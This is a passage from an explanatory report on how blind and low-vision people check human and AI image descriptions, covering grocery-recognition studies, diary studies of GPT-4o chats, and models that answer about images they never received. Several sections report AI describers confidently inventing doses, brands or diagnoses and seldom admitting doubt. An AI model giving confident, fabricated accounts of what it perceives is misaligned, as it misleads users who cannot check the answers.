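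The services differ in how they train and vet describers. *Helping Helpers* (2022) notes that Be My Eyes is free and has millions of volunteers, but doesn't guarantee their quality or require training in how blind people find their way around. Aira trains its agents. According to SeniorNavigator, a directory of services, they also pass background checks and sign privacy clauses. The checks and clauses protect a caller who has to show a stranger a bank statement, but they have little to do with whether the agent reads it correctly. Accountability matters for accuracy mainly because a company can retrain an agent who keeps making mistakes, while an anonymous crowd worker or a volunteer may never speak to the same caller again.

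Lee, Reddie and colleagues (2018), in *Conversations for Vision*, interviewed four Aira agents and eight users. The users recalled very few failures, even when asked about them directly. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because Aira helped recruit everyone, all the users were students, and users could report only the failures they had noticed.

The agents were frank about their limits. One had described a cross-section of a brain to a student without knowing the subject and was not satisfied with the result. Another said that callers expected him to know a street as if he had lived there all his life, when he might never have walked down it and could see only what the caller's camera showed. Aira lets agents message one another and pass a call to a colleague who knows more about the topic. An agent who hands over a call both admits uncertainty and finds the caller a better-informed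 describer.

The agents' work also shows when trust is reasonable. One agent loved guiding people who turned as soon as she told them to, and found it harder to guide those who stopped to ask whether they were going the right way. The people who stopped were doing what a careful judge does. Quick trust is fairly safe on a pavement, because a cane or a guide dog tests each instruction within a step or two, but a judge has no comparable test for a description of a diagram.

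At road crossings Aira takes the opposite approach and requires its agents to stay silent. Blind people learn to judge traffic by ear, and an agent's voice could distract them or drown out the traffic. The rule protects a check that doesn't depend on the describer, but it also prevents agents from warning of danger. One agent had twice watched a confused guide dog pull its owner into the middle of an intersection and had not been allowed to speak.

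### When people want a human

In a survey by the American Foundation for the Blind (AFB), 69% of app users said their choice between a human and AI depended on what they needed help with, while 28% preferred a human and 3% preferred AI. In *Layers of Image Description*, posted on AppleVis, a website for blind users of Apple products, Max Mode (2025) recommends involving a person whenever a mistake would have real consequences, such as when reading a medicine packet or checking whether food is safe.

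People also turn to humans to check the AI. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) studied users of Be My AI, the describer built into Be My Eyes, and found that they dealt with its fabrications by relying on what they already knew about a place or by asking a person. Be My Eyes' *How AI and Humans Are Transforming Accessibility* says the AI has increased demand for volunteers, though the company has an interest in saying so.

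A person can also often tell what the caller wants. *Beyond Visual Perception* found that Be My AI struggled to infer this and often needed explicit guidance. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports a similar result from a University of Maryland study, in which the app often gave long answers instead of the particular fact someone needed. One VizWiz user photographed two pillows of different colours and asked for the colour of "this neck pillow", trusting that a human would know which one she meant. When the answer is doubtful, a person can ask for another view, which provides new evidence and is more useful than a more carefully worded guess. VizWiz workers often told users how to take a better picture, and an agent on a live call can ask the caller to move the camera until the label is readable.

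Blind people have good reasons not to call a human every time. Gurari and colleagues list cost, delay, limited availability and the exposure of private information such as credit card numbers. Lee and colleagues add that many blind people worry about burdening those close to them. For a low-stakes question, a quick answer from an app may be the better choice even if it is less reliable.

According to Aira's *In case you missed it free Access AI open to all Explorers*, users of its AI describer can now ask a human interpreter, at no charge, to read the chat and judge whether the answers are accurate. A user's comment in AppleVis' *Access AI from AIRA Explorer* says that the check returns either an "OK" or a revised description. As with the five-cent correction, the person with the picture looks for the error, so the blind user doesn't have to guess what to ask. But an interpreter who reads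 the AI's answer first could be anchored by it too, particularly if the photograph is blurred. A user with a medicine bottle would get a more independent opinion by asking the interpreter to read the label before looking at the chat.

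## Checking by touch, by a new photo and by a second opinion

Someone holding a medicine bottle has more evidence than someone reading a stranger's tweet, because they can feel the bottle, shake it, turn it round and photograph it again. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors*, Hong and Kacorri (2024) tested how many errors people catch while holding the object. They gave 12 blind and low-vision people groceries and an app that often misidentified the items.

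### Fifteen groceries and an unreliable app

The researchers delivered 15 products and a phone to each participant's home and watched through a camera in a pair of smart glasses. Some of the products felt quite different, but others felt almost the same, such as Coca-Cola and Diet Coke or two flavours of LaCroix sparkling water. Participants first heard the list of products. They then picked up one item at a time, photographed it, listened to the app's label, and said whether they thought the label was right and how certain they were. After finishing all 15, they repeated the task in a different order.

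The app ran an image classifier, a model that chooses from a fixed list of labels. The researchers had trained it on 3,375 photographs that blind people had taken of these products for an earlier study. If its confidence was too low, it returned "Don't know", and the participant took more photos until it produced a label. Otherwise it gave the label with no sign of doubt. The labels were right 76% of the time.

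On average, participants noticed 49% of the wrong labels. The published averages correspond to these totals for all 12 people:

| | Participant accepted the label | Participant rejected the label |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 262 | 10 |
| Wrong label | 44 | 38 |

The totals give a slightly lower figure, 46%, because the 49% counts each person equally, however many errors they encountered. *Exploring Blind and Sighted Users' Interactions with Error-Prone Speech and Image Recognition* (Hong, 2021), a dissertation that describes the same experiment, reports that each person encountered between 4 and 13 errors.

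These participants caught about half the errors, no better than the lie-catchers in Bond and DePaulo's review, but they rejected only 4% of correct labels, while the lie-catchers rejected 39% of truths. A rejection therefore multiplied the odds that a label was wrong by about 13, compared with about 1.2 for a lie-catcher's verdict of "lie", and about four in five rejected labels were wrong. Acceptance was much less informative, since 14% of accepted labels were wrong, compared with 23% of all labels judged.

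The difference lies in what the participants could feel. One man said it was easy to tell diced tomatoes from chicken broth because broth is more liquid. Hong and Kacorri attribute the missed errors to products with similar shapes, textures and weights. One woman noticed a mistake with the LaCroix only when the app had called both cans apricot. She knew there was one can of each flavour, so the app had to be wrong about one of them, but she could not tell which by handling the cans.

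She could reason this way because she knew which products were in the set. Hong points out that people may not know this in real use. Someone unpacking their own shopping roughly knows what to expect, but a guest in a hotel bathroom does not. Four of the 12 participants were legally blind rather than totally blind or limited to perceiving light, and one of them used her remaining sight to judge the labels, so people with no useful sight might catch fewer errors than the average suggests.

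### Certainty and practice

Participants were certain or very certain about 90% of the correct labels they accepted, but also about 84% of the wrong ones, so their confidence did little to distinguish true from false among accepted labels. Confidence was more informative when they rejected a label. They were certain or very certain in 76% of justified rejections and 40% of false alarms. However, there were only about ten false alarms, and part of the gap may arise because the researchers counted the seven trials in which participants could not decide as very uncertain rejections.

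Afterwards, eight of the 12 disagreed that errors were hard to identify, perhaps because they did not know about the ones they had missed. In interviews before the experiment, participants discussed the apps they used in daily life, which gave 20 pairings of a person with an app. In nine of these, the person never checked the output. One man said that if Seeing AI told him he was holding a $5 bill, he believed it. A woman recalled sighted people pointing out mistakes a text-reading app had made that she had not noticed.

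Participants did no better when they went through the groceries a second time. They caught 51% of errors in the first round and 46% in the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. They decided faster, in about four seconds instead of seven, and felt less certain of their judgements, whether right or wrong, partly because the app sometimes gave the same item a different label the second time. When that happened, at least one of the labels had to be wrong, but the change seems to have made participants more doubtful in general without helping them find the error.

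### Photographing the object again

The app answered "Don't know" 216 times, and participants responded sensibly. They showed it another side of the object, either by turning the object (119 cases) or by moving the camera (29). They also moved the object elsewhere (23), held it differently (17) or changed the distance (11). In only ten cases they changed nothing. None were experts in machine learning, but they seemed to know that a model might recognise a packet from the front and not from the back.

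These retakes always ended in a label because the rules required participants to continue until they got one, but the label could still be wrong. The classifier could give a label with a confidence score as low as 0.4, so each extra photograph was another chance for a wrong label to pass that threshold. A label that comes after several refusals probably deserves less trust than one that comes at once, but the app presented both the same way.

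A judge can also take a new photograph to see whether the label changes. This can catch errors caused by the picture, such as blur or glare, but not errors the model makes with any picture of the object. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model labels 1,000 objects and gets 240 wrong. Half of the wrong labels come from bad photographs and change with a new one, while the other half come from products that the model always confuses. Of the 760 correct labels, 90% stay the same.

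If a second photograph gives the same label, the chance that the label is wrong falls from 24% to 15%. If the label changes, the chance that the first one was wrong rises to 61%. So one retake is worthwhile. But if a third photograph gives the same label again, the chance of error rises slightly, to 16%, because the model repeats its fixed confusions every time but occasionally changes a correct label. A user who hears "Coca-Cola" a third time may feel much surer without good reason.

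### Errors and checks in daily life

The grocery experiment used one app and a short list of answers. Alharbi and colleagues interviewed 26 blind people in September and October 2023, who described a wider range of errors. All of them used Seeing AI, and seven also used Be My AI, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.

Many of the errors involved text that an app had read correctly but put together badly. One person trying to follow a recipe on a brownie box heard lines of the recipe mixed with nutritional information. Another had a form with the date "10/01", meaning January 10th, which Seeing AI turned into an instruction to finish the paperwork by October 1st. A careful reader might have noticed that the original date was ambiguous, but the spoken sentence gave no sign of it.

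Apps also did badly with less familiar languages and objects. Two apps failed on Korean text, and Seeing AI failed on both languages when a page had English and Arabic side by side. One person had a T-shirt showing an Apsara, a dancer from Cambodian culture, wearing a crown, which Seeing AI described as an animal. The owner rejected this at once because they knew that none of their shirts had an animal on it.

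Everyday knowledge of this kind was often enough to catch an error. People could tell without a second opinion that an app was wrong when it read a web address as ending in "dot corn", called a snack "Heetos" or labelled their cat a rattlesnake. These errors are easy to catch because the false answer is absurd and the right one is obvious. The date on the form was a smaller error but a more dangerous one, because both dates were plausible.

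When knowledge wasn't enough, people used other senses. One interviewee could distinguish cans of beans, corn and tomatoes by shaking them. Another was looking for a particular dress shirt, which Seeing AI described as light blue. The interviewee judged from the feel of the fabric that it was probably the lavender one. Touch can't detect colour, but people can recognise a familiar shirt by its feel and remember its colour.

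The most decisive check in the interviews was a phone call. A school employee asked Be My AI for the extension number of an office phone, to give to family for emergencies, and dialled it as a test. The school counsellor's line rang instead of the phone on the desk, so the number was wrong. Searching online is a weaker check. One interviewee looked up unfamiliar brands that Seeing AI reported, which can expose an invented brand but not a real brand that the app has attached to the wrong product.

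Both studies predate the models of 2026. The classifier in the grocery experiment dates from 2021 or earlier, and its 24% error rate is weak evidence of how often a current describer is wrong. The limits of touch have not changed, since a can of Diet Coke still feels like a can of Coca-Cola, but knowledge of an app's typical mistakes goes out of date. Someone who has learned that an app says "corn" for "com" may find this useless with the next version. *Everyday Uncertainty* (Tang, Abdolrahmani and colleagues, 2025) lists constantly changing capabilities, along with errors and biases, among the difficulties that generative AI tools create for blind people.

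### Stakes and the cost of checking

The interviewees did not check everything. They tended to ask a trusted sighted person when a mistake would matter, and to leave smaller questions until someone was nearby. One person, on the way to university, would ask the driver whether an app had got a shirt's colour right. People also considered possible errors when choosing what to use AI for. One avoided using it to look for stains on clothes or to find something dropped on the floor, because the answers were hard to verify. Another mostly used it in low-risk situations, often when they already knew the answer.

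This is prudent, but it limits the app's usefulness. An app is most useful when it reports something the user could not have found out otherwise, and the user is least able to check those reports.

Checking takes time and effort even when it works. A better photograph may require several attempts, using camera guidance that identifies the edge in view but not how far to move. One interviewee compared this to an unpleasant game. Users have to turn a round medicine bottle while the app reads it. Asking a person can expose private information. One man limited this by asking his father where to point the camera on his utility bill to show the amount due but not his account number. Each bill had the same layout, so he could reuse the advice without showing anyone the page.

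Some interviewees wanted confidence ratings to help them decide when checking was worthwhile. One said that if an app reported reading a document with 80% accuracy, the user would know to find a person to read it. Another objected that the app has no original to compare its reading with, so it can rely only on its own measurements. The rating is indeed not an independent check, since it comes from the same system as the reading. As with the Twitter captions, someone would have to test whether the scores matched how often the app was right. A third interviewee had too much going on to think about why an app was wrong.

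Alharbi and colleagues treat all this checking as skilled work, and question whether blind people should have to do it. The effort involved can also explain some of the overtrust in the grocery experiment. Believing the label on a can of sparkling water does little harm if it turns out to be the wrong flavour, and checking every can would be more trouble. One of Hong and Kacorri's participants said that Seeing AI sometimes got the name of a canned soup wrong, but not by enough for him to count it as an error.

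### Which checks are independent

Touch is independent of the model, but both may fail to distinguish the same objects. Manufacturers often sell several varieties of a product in the same container with a similar design, so products that look alike to a classifier may also feel alike. If the label is "Coca-Cola" but the can contains Diet Coke, it feels just as it would if the label were right, so the likelihood ratio for that error is 1. This is probably why the check missed half of the errors even though it produced so few false alarms.

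A second app uses a different model, but it helps less than it seems to if the user gives it the same photograph. A label hidden by glare is hidden from both apps. The two models may also have learned from similar data and make the same mistakes. Switching modes within an app is a narrower test. When Seeing AI's document mode reported that no image was visible, one interviewee tried its short-text mode, which read the page but offered little protection against a misreading.

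Arguing with the same app hardly helps to check its description. The school employee told Be My AI that the extension number was wrong, and it apologised. Another user asked whether the "hiking pole" in a photograph was a white cane, and it kept calling the cane a hiking pole. Both users already knew the truth. Someone who didn't could not have reliably learned it from either reply.

A sighted person's opinion is more independent, but the interviewee who asked the driver about the shirt usually mentioned the colour the app had given, which could sway the driver's answer. The risk is greatest for shades between two colours, such as blue and lavender, because a polite driver could easily agree with either.

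### Claims with no check at hand

The table sorts some of these claims by whether a blind person can test them without another describer, human or artificial.

| Claim | Test without another describer |
|---|---|
| A container holds broth and not diced tomatoes | Shake it |
| This is the extension number of the phone on the desk | Dial it |
| A familiar shirt is lavender | Recognise the shirt by its fabric |
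| A new shirt is lavender | None |
| A word on a label | Often possible from the surrounding words |
| An expiry date or the amount on a bill | Only if it clashes with something already known |
| What is in a stranger's online picture | Only the text around it |

Printed text is the most awkward case. Touch cannot help with flat print, and context helps readers correct words much better than numbers. A wrong digit is harder to notice because it produces another plausible date, price or dose, instead of the nonsense that a wrong letter usually produces. Apps read print fairly well and readers can fix many of the remaining errors from context, which can make them too confident that the numbers are right. Yet when Hong and Kacorri asked which errors mattered most, the most common answers were bills, currency, expiry dates and other important numbers.

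With an online picture, the user cannot even take a new photograph. They can send the same file to a second app or ask a person, but every further opinion is based on the same image.

Software that hides private content in a user's own photographs creates a similar problem. It blurs or masks something, such as a bank card, before the picture goes to a describer. The user can check the card by touch but not the edited picture, so they may not notice if the software fails to hide it. Alharbi, Cheong and colleagues (2025), in *Trying to Piece It Together*, asked whether short descriptions of an object's colour, dimensions or distance could help blind people find such failures. They first interviewed 26 blind people about two versions of the software, one that hides a chosen object and one that hides everything except that object. They then played fictional audio examples to 16 blind people in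 seven focus groups.

Most participants did not find the descriptions useful. Colour was the least popular detail, particularly among people born blind, who had no experience of it. Dimensions could fit many objects, and distance depended on where the camera was. These details may be accurate and still have a likelihood ratio close to 1. If the software has hidden a library card by mistake and left the bank card visible, reporting the size of the hidden object won't reveal the error.

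Participants preferred the software to name the object, mention any text or logo on it, and list other things nearby, so that they could compare the description with what they knew of the room. If someone keeps a bank card beside a blue mug and a keyboard, the word "mug" is more useful than "blue". The focus groups recorded preferences but did not measure how many failures people caught. The software can also misidentify objects, and a list of familiar things nearby could make a mistaken description of the card easier to believe.

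## Fluent AI answers and follow-up questions

Recent AI describers name objects, read logos and mention the surroundings unprompted, and users can ask them for more. For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues recorded how 20 blind and low-vision people used an app built by the researchers on OpenAI's GPT-4o over two weeks in late 2024. Participants took a photo, heard a one-sentence description and could then ask about it in a chat. They used the app 551 times and asked at least one question in 375 of those sessions.

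### Good descriptions, worse answers

The researchers checked each description against its photo. They counted any information without matching visual evidence as a hallucination, including misreadings as well as fabrications. A description scored 3 if it had no hallucinations, 2 if it had one and 1 if it had more. The average score was 2.9, and 92% of descriptions had no hallucinations.

The answers to follow-up questions were much worse. The researchers first set aside questions that the photo could not settle, which left 549. They then sorted the responses:

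| Response | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 311 | 57% |
| Incomplete, but nothing false | 35 | 6% |
| Partly false | 43 | 8% |
| Entirely false | 79 | 14% |
| Declined to answer | 59 | 11% |
| Ignored the question, or a technical failure | 22 | 4% |

Of the questions, 22% got a response containing something false. Among the questions that got an answer, the rate was 26%, about three times the rate for descriptions (8%).

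Questions about text were the most common and got the most false answers. Of the app's 118 answers to them, 54 (46%) contained something false. It got oven temperatures, cooking times and medicine doses wrong, and an answer of 100 mg sounds as plausible as one of 200 mg. It also declined 28 text questions, mostly because the content looked sensitive, as with a private letter. When the text was unreadable, it still tried to answer and sounded confident, so users could not take its refusals as a sign that it would decline whenever it was unable to answer correctly.

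Participants rated their trust at 3.76 out of 5 and their satisfaction at 4.13. Only 26 of the 446 completed surveys gave either of the two lowest trust ratings. Low ratings usually came from people who had found an error by acting on the answer, asking someone, or already knowing better. One person went to the wrong airplane seat. Another asked whether some cheese had blue mold. The app said it didn't, but a friend nearby could see the mold.

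These ratings can't give a miss rate, because people rated each use as a whole, not each answer. They do suggest that people trusted the app too much. One participant gradually stopped cross-checking because the app had so often been right. Its track record is a sensible basis for trusting its descriptions, but a poor guide to how well it reads a dose.

### Why more questions can bring more errors

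A describer that chooses its own content can keep to whatever is large and clear, but when it answers a question, the questioner chooses the topic. Participants asked about details the description had left out, such as small print and exact positions, which photos often show poorly.

Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues suspect that training adds to the problem. Developers train models on human ratings, and raters may prefer a helpful, plausible answer to an admission of doubt. The diary study did not test this. The researchers also cite work showing that models become less reliable as conversations grow longer, but their participants asked fewer than two questions per conversation on average, so the drop in accuracy probably has more to do with what people asked than with how long the conversations were.

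Each question also adds a chance of error. If 22% of questions got a false response and the errors were independent, someone who asked three questions would hear at least one falsehood 53% of the time. They would hear more facts too, but would have no easy way to tell them from the falsehoods.

Contradictions might expose a false description, as they can when a judge questions a sighted person, but a chatbot can avoid them more easily. The app sent GPT-4o the whole conversation along with each new question, so the model could make its next answer consistent with its last one. If it has already named the wrong soup, it can give a normal cooking time for that soup, which is also wrong but agrees with the first answer.

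### Which answers blind people believe

In *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 20 blind and low-vision people and 20 sighted people to rate long answers to questions from the VizWiz app. The answers came from GPT-4V, paid human describers experienced in describing images for blind people, and an early version of Google's Gemini. Blind raters judged how likely each answer was to be correct, sometimes with a short description of the photo. Sighted raters either did the same without the photo or judged correctness while looking at it.

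Blind raters gave the answers an average plausibility of 0.84 out of 1, and rated all three sources highly. Sighted raters who could see the photos found Gemini's answers significantly less correct than the others. An automatic comparison with the original VizWiz answers also scored Gemini lowest, at 0.63, against 0.76 for GPT-4V and 0.71 for the human describers, though this measure agreed only moderately with human ratings. Blind raters also tended to find incorrect answers more plausible than sighted raters did, though Huh and colleagues don't report by how much. The difference is a reason for caution about experiments that use sighted people without the picture as stand-ins for blind people, as the study of questions about tweets mostly did.

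In interviews, blind raters said they trusted an answer more when it was detailed and less when it expressed uncertainty. GPT-4V and the human describers gave plenty of detail but often mentioned that the photo was poor. Gemini's answers seldom expressed doubt, and people trusted them even though they were short.

Gemini's confidence was misleading because it usually answered even unanswerable questions. Most VizWiz workers had considered 230 of the 600 questions in the full dataset unanswerable, usually because of the photo. Gemini declined only 14% of these, compared with 57% for the human describers and 82% for GPT-4V. These rates imply that about 35% of the questions Gemini answered were unanswerable, compared with about 13% for GPT-4V.

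These labels are imperfect, since the human describers answered 99 of the 230. Still, a judge who compares two describers by how often they hedge may favor the one that is less willing to admit doubt.

Instructions can change how willing a model is to answer. When the researchers told Gemini to decline unanswerable questions, the share it declined rose from 14% to 51%. It also declined about 17% of answerable questions, up from under 3%, so users would have received fewer false answers but lost some true ones.

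### When the photo is bad

Unanswerable photos are common because aiming a camera is hard when you can't see the result. In the survey by Garg and colleagues, two-thirds of those who answered the question said taking a good photo was the hardest part of getting a caption. Even when an app reported that a photo was not good enough, respondents were on average slightly to somewhat confident that they knew why. Six of the 86 were very or extremely confident. More than half rarely or never checked product captions with a sighted person.

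The researchers then tested four models on 1,859 product photos taken by blind people. They kept only photos that at least three of five crowd workers could describe, so a person could usually make out something useful in them. A caption counted as correct only if it gave the product, brand and variety without a serious error.

| Photos | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
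| No flaws (729) | 98% | 96% | 86% | 87% |
| Blurred only (143) | 78% | 79% | 50% | 52% |
| Badly framed only (250) | 84% | 76% | 56% | 50% |
| Rotated only (55) | 89% | 87% | 71% | 35% |
| Blurred, badly framed and rotated (132) | 64% | 65% | 27% | 16% |
| All flawed photos (1,130) | 75% | 72% | 44% | 36% |

The failures include captions that left out the flavor as well as captions that said something false. But photo quality matters a great deal. GPT-4.1 failed on 16% of photos across the whole set, and a user who can't tell a good photo from a flawed one can rely only on that overall rate.

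Some of the captions show how models infer a familiar product from a fragment of its label. One photo cut off the name on a package of Tide Pods, leaving "Tid" and "DS", and GPT-4.1 and Gemini completed it correctly. Molmo labeled a carton of O Organics almond milk as Horizon Organic, a different brand, apparently because it had read the word "organics". The user hears a brand name whether the model inferred it correctly or not.

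### Answering without the picture

A model can also answer questions about a picture it was never given. Asadi and colleagues asked leading models 200 such questions, such as what type of fracture an X-ray showed, and found that they confidently described the missing pictures more than 60% of the time. With added instructions like those researchers commonly use in evaluations, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The models date from late 2025, and the rate varies with the test. In OpenAI's own test with missing charts, the rate was much lower for one of its GPT-5 models.

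These answers were often right, so even a good score doesn't show that a model used the image. On six standard tests of visual understanding, four leading models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their accuracy when the researchers withheld the images. Luck explains part of this, since most of the questions were multiple choice, but the wording of a question can also give away its answer. The researchers trained a small text-only model on chest X-ray questions with the X-rays removed. On new questions from the same collection, it beat every leading model they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average.

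Ahmed and colleagues, who blame the way developers train these models, give a formula for how little a model can lose by ignoring the picture. The extra penalty in training is

uncertainty about the answer given the question − uncertainty given the question and the picture

A model that ignores the picture incurs an extra penalty equal to the information the picture adds. Suppose the model is learning to answer yes-or-no questions that the picture always settles. If half the answers are yes, the extra penalty is 1 bit per question. It falls to 0.47 bits if 90% are yes, and to 0.08 bits if 99% are yes.

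The same researchers suppose that a model fills in the picture that usually comes with a question. This would explain a bias that Asadi and colleagues found when they repeatedly asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images that did not exist. The model reported disease more often than normal results, and heart attacks and melanoma were among its most common diagnoses. People tend to collect and publish medical images that show something wrong, so the usual picture would be one of disease.

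By the same reasoning, a photo too blurred to read should have a similar effect to a missing one, because it adds little to the question. A model may also ignore a clear photo. *Mirage Probes* (2026) points out that nobody can tell this from the answer alone, so it compares the model's answers with and without the image. A blind user could try a crude version of this test by covering the lens, taking a photo and sending it with the same question. If the same specific answer comes back, the original photo probably contributed little. A refusal would tell the user less, because a model that declines to answer about a black image may still guess about a blurred one.

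Retraining makes models less likely to answer without the right picture. Ahmed and colleagues trained ten smaller models, some more than once, to decline when the picture was blank or was not the one the question was about. The models answered anyway in 45% to 88% of such cases before this training and in 3% to 18% afterward. They stopped describing blank images entirely, and the remaining failures were mostly with a wrong picture of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The retrained models also sometimes declined valid pictures, at rates from 3.5% to 25% across four training runs of one model.

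### Why a plausible answer may be a guess

A judge without the picture can check whether an answer is plausible, but a model that can't read the picture answers with what one would expect it to show. If both rely on the same common knowledge, the judge will probably find the model's guess plausible, so the judge can't use plausibility to tell whether the model read the picture or guessed.

It can even be misleading. In an invented case, a blind person photographs 1,000 cans of soup, of which 700 are tomato, 200 chicken and 100 lentil. The model reads 60% of each kind correctly and guesses "tomato" for the rest.

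| Answer | Times given | Times correct |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato | 820 | 700 (85%) |
| Chicken | 120 | 120 (100%) |
| Lentil | 60 | 60 (100%) |

Every false claim gives the most plausible answer, so a judge who accepts plausible answers such as "tomato" and doubts less plausible ones such as "lentil" misses all 120 false claims and rejects 60 true ones.

Real models also misread evidence, and a misreading can be surprising. The captioner that reported a skateboard in a political tweet made errors that a judge could have caught by checking whether the descriptions were plausible. The argument applies to errors that come from guessing, and it is stronger when the model has better general knowledge.

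Whether the judge catches a false guess also depends on whether they know something the model doesn't. Someone who never buys tomato soup would catch the guess at once, just as the owner of the Cambodian T-shirt knew that none of their shirts had an animal on it. Private knowledge is a much better check than general knowledge because the model is unlikely to have it. A doctor who saw many of Gemini's imaginary diagnoses might also notice too many heart attacks, even though any one of them could be true.

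A hard-to-guess detail is good evidence that the model can see the picture, but only once the judge has confirmed the detail. Models in the missing-picture tests also supplied license plate numbers and expiration dates, though they had no picture to read them from.

The evidence for the argument is indirect. Blind raters found answers from a less accurate model highly plausible, and Asadi and colleagues saw no noticeable difference between descriptions of real and missing pictures. Neither study gave blind people a mixture of both kinds of description and counted how many of the guessed ones they believed.

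### How often current models misperceive

Guessing matters less if models seldom need to guess, and they have improved a great deal since the diary study. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Just over half of the questions included images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. People who tried a sample of the questions got 91% right.

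The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers also calculated how often a model would get all four variants right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row. The top five models averaged 86%. The best, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92%, and the weakest of the 18 scored 19%. The researchers chose questions that at least one earlier model had answered incorrectly, so these figures don't show how often models make errors in everyday use.

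About 73% of the wrong answers were errors of visual perception. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting (23%). An AI model assigned these causes, and a second one agreed on 84% of cases. In 40% of the failures the answer was a near miss, such as a count that was off by one, which is as plausible as the right answer to someone who can't see the picture.

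More reasoning doesn't help much with this. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's score on the 16-answer measure from 55% to 98% for mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% for vision. Asking again may not help either. GPT-6.2 Astra failed at least one of four tries on 2.5% of questions and all four on 2.1%, so when it failed once, it usually failed every time.

Anthropic's models hedged, by expressing doubt or offering alternatives, in 39% of their failures, Google's in 14% and OpenAI's in 7%. Kelly and colleagues did not count hedges in correct answers, so these figures don't show whether a hedge is a sign of error. The models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of the cases where they were wrong.

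Models make many more errors on harder tests. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), which includes GPT-6 Astra, the best score for recognizing the content of text was 45%. Before the researchers added that model, the other eight had all failed the same 16% of the 2,876 items in all three runs, including 62% of the counting items. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) attributes 53% of 8,573 failures by 24 models to perception. On tasks that five or more models failed, typically 80% of those models failed for the same reason, so a user who turns to a second model may run into the same weakness.

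## Comparing nine descriptions of one image

A second model is still worth consulting if it often gets right what the first got wrong. Many blind people already try a second app when they doubt the first, but this is slow when a screen reader has to read paragraph-long descriptions aloud. Chen and colleagues built a prototype that collects descriptions from several models at once, and tested whether comparing them helps people spot errors.

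### Fifteen people and three formats

Nine of the 15 participants were totally blind and six had some light perception. All had used AI describers. The researchers chose nine pictures they expected to produce varied descriptions. Three were hard for models to interpret: a map of Americans' European ancestry, a chart of references to alcohol in Taylor Swift's lyrics, and the control panel of a washing machine. Another three were poor photographs of a computer screen, some medication and a trading card. The other three involved matters of opinion, such as whether a shirt matched a pair of pants.

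For each picture, participants got a single description, a list of nine descriptions (three each from GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro), or a summary of those nine. The summary showed what the models agreed on, what they disagreed on and what only some of them mentioned. It came with a merged description that kept the alternatives, such as a coffee table with a "marble or glass or wood" top.

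Participants had up to four minutes per picture to point out unreliable claims, meaning any that were false, speculative (impossible to confirm from the picture) or a matter of opinion. Each person used each format for three pictures, for a total of 45 readings per format.

On average, participants flagged 0.53 claims per picture with one description, 2.24 with the list and 2.62 with the summary. They rated the descriptions' reliability at 5.78 out of 7 with one description, 4.76 with the list and 3.93 with the summary. Before the test, they had rated AI descriptions in general at 4.56. They therefore considered a single description more reliable than AI descriptions in general, even though the pictures were deliberately difficult. The Twitter users who distrusted captions in principle but explained away the wrong ones showed a similar gap.

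### Better judgement or more suspicion

The researchers compared each flag with the picture to see whether it was justified.

| What participants flagged | One description | List of nine | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A false claim | 7 | 42 | 63 |
| A speculative claim | 11 | 27 | 28 |
| A sound claim (false alarm) | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| A matter of opinion | 1 | 12 | 13 |
| Something irrelevant | 0 | 3 | 1 |
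| All flags | 24 | 101 | 118 |

Excluding opinions and irrelevant comments, 18 of 23 flags (78%) were correct with one description, 69 of 86 (80%) with the list, and 91 of 104 (88%) with the summary. With so few flags, these differences are too small to show that one format made flags more accurate than another.

More importantly, accuracy didn't fall as the number of flags rose. Compared with the single description, the summary led to 73 more correct flags and only eight more false alarms. If the longer formats had only made participants suspicious, they would have flagged sound and unsound claims alike, so they were using something that differed between the two.

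This does not show that they caught a larger share of the errors, because nine descriptions contain more false claims than one. Some of the errors people caught in the list or the summary were errors a reader of one description would never have seen. For example, if GPT-4o correctly calls a table top marble and another model calls it glass, the comparison both introduces the false claim and helps the reader doubt it.

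Chen and colleagues don't report how many false claims the descriptions contained, so we can't calculate what share participants caught. Someone who correctly flags two false claims has caught all of them if there were two and a fifth of them if there were ten. The grocery experiment could measure misses because each product had one label, which was either right or wrong. Chen and colleagues' low figure for single descriptions is still worrying, because participants identified only seven false claims in 45 readings of descriptions of difficult pictures.

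The summary of agreements and disagreements lowered perceived reliability significantly more than the list did, but the researchers report no significant difference in the number of flags. A heading that announces disagreements may itself create some doubt. But the summary was easier to use. Thirteen of the 15 participants said the list was too much to process, because a screen reader reads the descriptions one after another and the listener has to remember them all. Eleven ranked the summary first.

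### Detail and hedging

When participants saw only one description, they had to judge it by how it sounded. They gave lack of detail as the reason for 13 of their 24 flags, uncertain language for five, previous experience with AI models for four and other reasons for two. Their experience with models was specific and useful. For example, two people distrusted the numbers on the map because they knew models often get numbers wrong.

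Listeners have good reason to be dissatisfied when a description lacks detail, but an omission doesn't make the rest of the description false. One participant complained that a description of medication left out the dosage and ingredients, which were what she wanted to know. An invented dosage would satisfy her more than being told that the describer couldn't read the label.

In an invented example, two describers each receive 500 blurred photographs of medicine labels and can read the dose in 200 of them. One gives those 200 doses and says it can't read the rest. The other also gives those 200 but guesses the remaining 300, and gets 30 right. A judge who accepts every description with a dose and rejects every description without one will reject 300 descriptions from the first describer that contain nothing false, and accept 270 false doses from the second.

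Hedging can mislead in the same way. One participant considered a description of the Taylor Swift chart very reliable because it contained no "perhaps" or "there may be" and "sounded more factual", but it was among the descriptions with the most factual errors. Another was troubled that a description said an object "appears to be" a baseball card but then stated without hedging that it was from the Phillies. The object was a baseball card, but the caption the researchers list for the photograph names a member of the Padres, so the description was apparently wrong about the team.

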